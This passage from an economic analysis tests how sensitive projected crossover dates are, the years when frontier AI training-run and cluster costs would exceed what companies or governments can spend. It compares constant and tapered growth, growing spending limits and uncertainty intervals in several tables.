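The crossover date is more sensitive to GPT-4's assumed cost if growth tapers than if it stays constant. If GPT-4 cost $100 million instead of $50 million, the crossover comes 0.8 years earlier under constant growth but 2.2 years earlier, in 2032, under the taper. If it cost $25 million, the tapered date comes 2.5 years later, in 2037. Across Scharre's interval of $30 million to $90 million, the date varies by little more than a year under constant growth and by nearly four years under the taper.

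The starting cost may also be more uncertain than he allows. Cottier and colleagues simulated the errors in their own method and found that the amortized cost of a model trained on GPUs could be 0.3 to 4 times their estimate (a 90% interval). For GPT-4, which they estimate at $40 million, that means $12 million to $160 million. Across that range, the crossover falls between 2027 and 2030 under constant growth, and between 2031 and 2040 under the taper.

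Both formulas use only the ratio of the limit to the starting cost. Doubling the limit therefore has exactly the same effect as halving the starting cost, and the same arithmetic covers both:

| Corporate limit | Constant growth | Tapered growth |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2028 | 2032 |
| $20 billion | 2029 | 2034 |
| $50 billion | 2030 | 2038 |
| $100 billion | 2030 | 2041 |
| $200 billion | 2031 | 2044 |

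Raising the cost threshold tenfold, from $20 billion to $200 billion, delays the date by 2.7 years under constant growth and by almost ten under the taper. A US government project on the scale of NASA's peak could spend about $200 billion in a year, so these delays are also how long a government could keep paying after companies had dropped out.

### Restarting from 2026

The calculations so far start from a model trained in 2022, but enough has happened since to start again from the present. Suppose the most expensive run costs $1 billion at the end of 2026, roughly the middle of the range of estimates from data centres and company accounts. The table shows how long it would then take for a run to cost $20 billion or $200 billion at four constant growth rates.

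| Growth in cost per year | Doubling time | Reaches $20 billion | Reaches $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 6.6 months | 2.4 years (2029) | 4.2 years (2031) |
| 2.4 times | 9.5 months | 3.4 years (2030) | 6.1 years (2033) |
| 2.0 times | 12 months | 4.3 years (2031) | 7.6 years (2034) |
| 1.5 times | 20.5 months | 7.4 years (2034) | 13.1 years (2040) |

The fastest rate is Epoch AI's recent estimate, and the 2.4-fold rate is the one Cottier and colleagues measured up to 2023. The slowest is an illustration, close to the rate that growth slows to in 2029 in Scharre's projection. If the run cost $500 million instead of $1 billion, the dates would be 0.8 years later at the 2.4-fold rate and 1.7 years later at the 1.5-fold rate. If it cost $2 billion, they would be earlier by the same amounts.

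A cost of $1 billion at the end of 2026 is close to the $1.2 billion that Scharre's tapered curve gives for the start of 2027, and well below the $3.6 billion on his constant-growth curve. But if the cost then grew 2.4-fold each year, it would pass $20 billion in 2030, more than four years before the tapered date. A training run that matches the tapered curve today is therefore poor evidence for a crossover in the mid-2030s, because that date depends mostly on how much growth slows later.

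The date also depends on when cost growth starts to slow. Under Scharre's rule, the doubling time has already lengthened to about 17 months by the end of 2026, and the cost of a frontier training run would rise from $1 billion then to $20 billion in 2035. If costs are still growing 2.4-fold a year and the doubling time only now starts to lengthen by 1.5 months a year, the cost would reach $20 billion in 2031.

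#### The cost of a whole cluster

The largest cluster costs much more than a training run, so it needs a different limit. Colossus 2 is estimated to cost $30 billion to $36 billion, which is already above the $20 billion limit for a run. A limit of $200 billion is better because, at Epoch AI's rates, a cluster at that price would cost about $45 billion a year to own and operate, close to the $50 billion that a large company could spend on research and training in 2026.

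Starting from $33 billion at the end of 2026, the price of the largest cluster would develop as follows:

| Growth in price per year | Reaches $200 billion | Reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.0 years (around the start of 2029) | 3.7 years (2030) |
| 2.3 times | 2.2 years (2029) | 4.1 years (2031) |
| 1.5 times | 4.4 years (2031) | 8.4 years (2035) |

The growth rate of 2.5 comes from Cottier and colleagues, who gave it a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.0. At any rate in that interval, the cluster's cost passes $200 billion between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The growth rate matters little here because the cost only has to grow sixfold. The cost of a single run has to grow twentyfold to pass $20 billion, which takes longer, so an error in the growth rate would move that date more.

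Annual budgets are even closer to their limit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $26 billion a year on training, research and its own use of Claude. If that grew 2.4-fold a year, it would pass $50 billion in about nine months. But if a company did spend $60 billion on research in 2027, the estimate of the limit would have to rise, because the company would have shown that it could afford that much. An outsider can therefore recognise the limit on annual budgets only when spending stops growing for lack of money.

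### A limit that grows

Every date so far marks the point where rising costs would pass a fixed limit on what companies can spend. Companies have become able to spend more since 2022, and a growing limit delays the crossover.

Suppose a run costs C today and its cost grows by a factor of c each year, while the limit is L today and grows by a factor of l. After t years the cost is C × cᵗ and the limit is L × lᵗ. They are equal when (c/l)ᵗ = L/C. Taking logarithms gives the wait:

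t = ln(L/C) / (ln c − ln l)

The top of the fraction measures how far the cost is below the limit, and the bottom measures how quickly the cost catches up. With a limit of $50 billion, the cost starts at $1 billion and has a factor of 50 to make up. If the limit stays fixed and the cost grows 2.4-fold a year, the cost reaches the limit in 4.5 years. If the limit grows by 26% a year, as it may have done between 2022 and 2026, the cost gains on it by a factor of only 2.4/1.26, or 1.9, each year and takes 6.1 years to reach it.

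| Growth of the limit per year | Wait if cost grows 2.4 times a year | Wait if cost grows 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 years | 9.6 years |
| 11% | 5.1 years | 13 years |
| 26% | 6.1 years | 22 years |
| 46% | 7.9 years | 145 years |
| 50% | 8.3 years | Never |
| 100% | 21 years | Never |
| 140% | Never | Never |

The rates of 11%, 26% and 46% are the low, central and high estimates of how fast the limit has grown each year since 2022. When costs grow quickly, the choice among them moves the crossover by less than three years. When costs grow by only 50% a year, the low rate puts the crossover in 2040 and the high rate puts it 145 years away. The 145-year figure arises because the formula divides by a number close to zero when the two growth rates are nearly equal, so it is not a forecast.

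If the limit grows as fast as the cost, the denominator is zero and the cost never reaches the limit. For example, if both grew 2.4-fold a year for five years, the run would cost $80 billion and the limit would be $4 trillion, still 50 times as high. Growth that fast could not last long, because the limit would soon exceed the output of the US economy. But equal growth at a lower rate, such as 20% or 30% a year, could last much longer.

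These waits are too long because they compare the cost of a single run with a whole year's budget. The limit for one run is lower, at $5 billion to $12.5 billion in 2026, and is also assumed to grow by 26% a year. The cost of a run would reach that limit between mid-2029 and late 2030 if it grows 2.4-fold a year, or between 2036 and 2041 if it grows 1.5-fold.

#### The taper and a growing limit

Scharre's main projection is very sensitive to this change. His tapered cost grows more slowly each year, so a steadily growing limit must eventually grow faster than the cost. If that happens before the two meet, they never will. Starting from his own figures of $50 million and $20 billion in 2022:

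| Growth of the limit per year since 2022 | Crossover on the tapered curve |
|---|---|
| None | 2034 |
| 5% | 2037 |
| 10% | 2042 |
| 11% | 2044 |
| More than about 13% | Never |

If the limit on what a company could spend grows 26% a year, the cost of a training run comes closest to that limit in about 2039, when a run costs around $75 billion and the limit is more than $1 trillion. Scharre's costs are in 2022 dollars, so the limit's growth should be adjusted for inflation, but it would still be well above 13%. If training costs instead grow at a constant rate, 26% growth in the limit delays the crossover only from 2029 to 2031.

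The date therefore falls in the mid to late 2030s only if growth in training costs slows early and the limit hardly grows. These two assumptions are hard to reconcile. If companies keep finding more money for AI, they have less reason to slow the growth of their training budgets. If they don't, growth could stop sooner than the taper implies. Scharre avoids this problem only by holding the limit at its level when he wrote.

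#### What the limit's growth depends on

The limit on corporate spending can rise for years only if AI earns more. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) argues that the leading developers are becoming more profitable because demand for inference (customers' use of finished models) is growing faster than the cost of training and research. If that continued, developers could pay for larger training runs from their own sales, and the cost might never reach the limit.

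Anthropic's accounts support this for revenue, which grew about fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its computing for training, research and internal use grew fivefold. Comparing computing costs alone gives the opposite impression, because spending on serving paying customers only a little more than doubled. Revenue per dollar of computing rose sharply, and it is doubtful that it can rise as fast again.

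Morningstar also lists developments that would undermine its forecast, including open models that nearly match the best closed ones, a shift to free small models that run on people's own devices, and public opposition to data centres. The first two would reduce what developers can charge. Prices are already falling. Live Trading News' *AI Development* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic cut its price by a fifth with a new model, and that OpenAI roughly halved some of its prices.

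Total spending on AI is another rough guide to the corporate limit. Live Trading News reports estimates by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure will rise by 51% in 2026, to $1.48 trillion, and that total AI spending will grow by 49% in 2026 and 36% in 2027. If the corporate limit grew by 51% a year, the cost of the $1 billion run would reach it in 8.5 years if that cost grew 2.4-fold a year, and never if it grew 1.5-fold. These figures are secondhand, cover all buyers and are partly inflated by memory prices, and one company's limit may not grow at the same rate. Still, the expected slowdown to 36% is a reason not to project the fastest recent growth far ahead.

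### Which assumptions matter most

The next table ranks the assumptions by how far they move the tapered date, using a limit of $20 billion in 2022. The order depends partly on the range chosen for each. "Cost measure" compares the cost of the final run alone with ten times that cost. The factor of ten is the ratio of OpenAI's total research computing to its final runs in 2024.

| Assumption | Values compared | Constant growth | Tapered growth |
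|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the limit | None or 26% a year | 2029 or 2031 | 2034 or never |
| Taper | None to 3 months a year | | 2029 to 2046 |
| Size of the limit | $20 billion to $200 billion | 2029 to 2031 | 2034 to 2044 |
| Starting doubling time | 7.3 to 13.5 months | 2027 to 2031 | 2031 to 2039 |
| Cost measure | Final run, or ten times as much | 2029 or 2026 | 2034 or 2028 |
| Starting cost | $90 million to $30 million | 2028 to 2029 | 2032 to 2036 |

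Under constant growth, the doubling time affects the date most, but no assumption in the table moves it outside 2026 to 2031. The dates in the last column vary much more because of the taper, which increases the effect of every other uncertainty.

One entry can be checked against actual spending. At a constant rate of growth, ten times the cost of a final training run passes $20 billion in spring 2026, and Anthropic's spending on training and research in 2026 has come close to that amount. The match is partly luck, because the factor of ten comes from a single year at another company.

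If every input changes by the same percentage, the starting doubling time moves the date most. Under the taper, a 10% longer doubling time delays the crossover by 1.3 years, a 10% stronger taper by 0.8 years, and a 10% higher limit by four months. The doubling time comes lower in the ranking because researchers have measured it to within about 40% at worst, whereas the taper could plausibly be zero or twice what Scharre assumed. The limit also matters because reasonable people can disagree about it by a factor of ten.

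Better data would therefore help most on whether growth is slowing and how much developers can raise and earn, the questions that have been measured least. Several years of such data would change the range of tapered dates much more than another careful study of training costs up to 2023, which could narrow the interval for past growth but would hardly change the range of dates.

### Why an interval on one growth rate is too narrow

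Scharre's interval of 7.3 to 13.5 months combines the errors in two measurements. Training computation doubled every 5.7 to 8.6 months, and the price-performance of chips doubled every 1.6 to 2.9 years. The usual way to combine independent errors is to add their squares and take the square root, and doing this with the two growth rates gives exactly Scharre's interval. If both errors were instead at their limits and compounded each other, the range would be 6.8 to 15.6 months, and the tapered date would run from 2030 to 2042 instead of 2031 to 2039.

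Both ranges cover only the scatter around one trend line, not the possibility that researchers fitted the line to the wrong models or years. Epoch AI's recent growth rate of 3.5 times a year means doubling every 6.6 months, while its 2023 rate for large models, about 1.6 times a year, means doubling every 18 months. Both rates fall outside Scharre's 95% interval, one below it and one above.

In Epoch AI's 2023 study, changing which systems set the trend moved the projected date by 15 years. Cottier's naive projection used the trend for systems of all sizes and gave 2032, with an interval of 2031 to 2036. When he extended the trend for the 25 large systems from the same starting cost to the same threshold, he got 2047, with an interval of 2035 to 2071. Neither interval contains the other's central date, although both come from the same dataset. His own best guess was 2036, which he moved to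 2040 after taking other people's views into account.

The choice of years had a similar effect. Cottier estimated growth over several periods. Using the general trend in chip prices, he found rates from 2.8 to 3.8 times a year. Using the prices of the actual chips, which he had for only 48 systems, he found rates from 2.2 to 6.9 times a year, and the 90% intervals at the two extremes did not overlap. He expected more data to remove most of that difference. Cottier and colleagues later found a steadier rate when they varied how many of the largest models they counted each year, but leaving out Google's chips made a larger difference.

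Future growth may not match past growth, however precisely past growth is measured. This is the third source of uncertainty in Scharre's appendix, and the only one for which he gives no interval, because he has no data from which to calculate one. The 95% band he draws is around his tapered curve, not the taper itself. With the taper held at 1.5 months, the interval for past growth gives dates spanning eight years. If the taper can be anything from zero to three months, the dates run from 2027 to 2056, even with the limit fixed at $20 billion.
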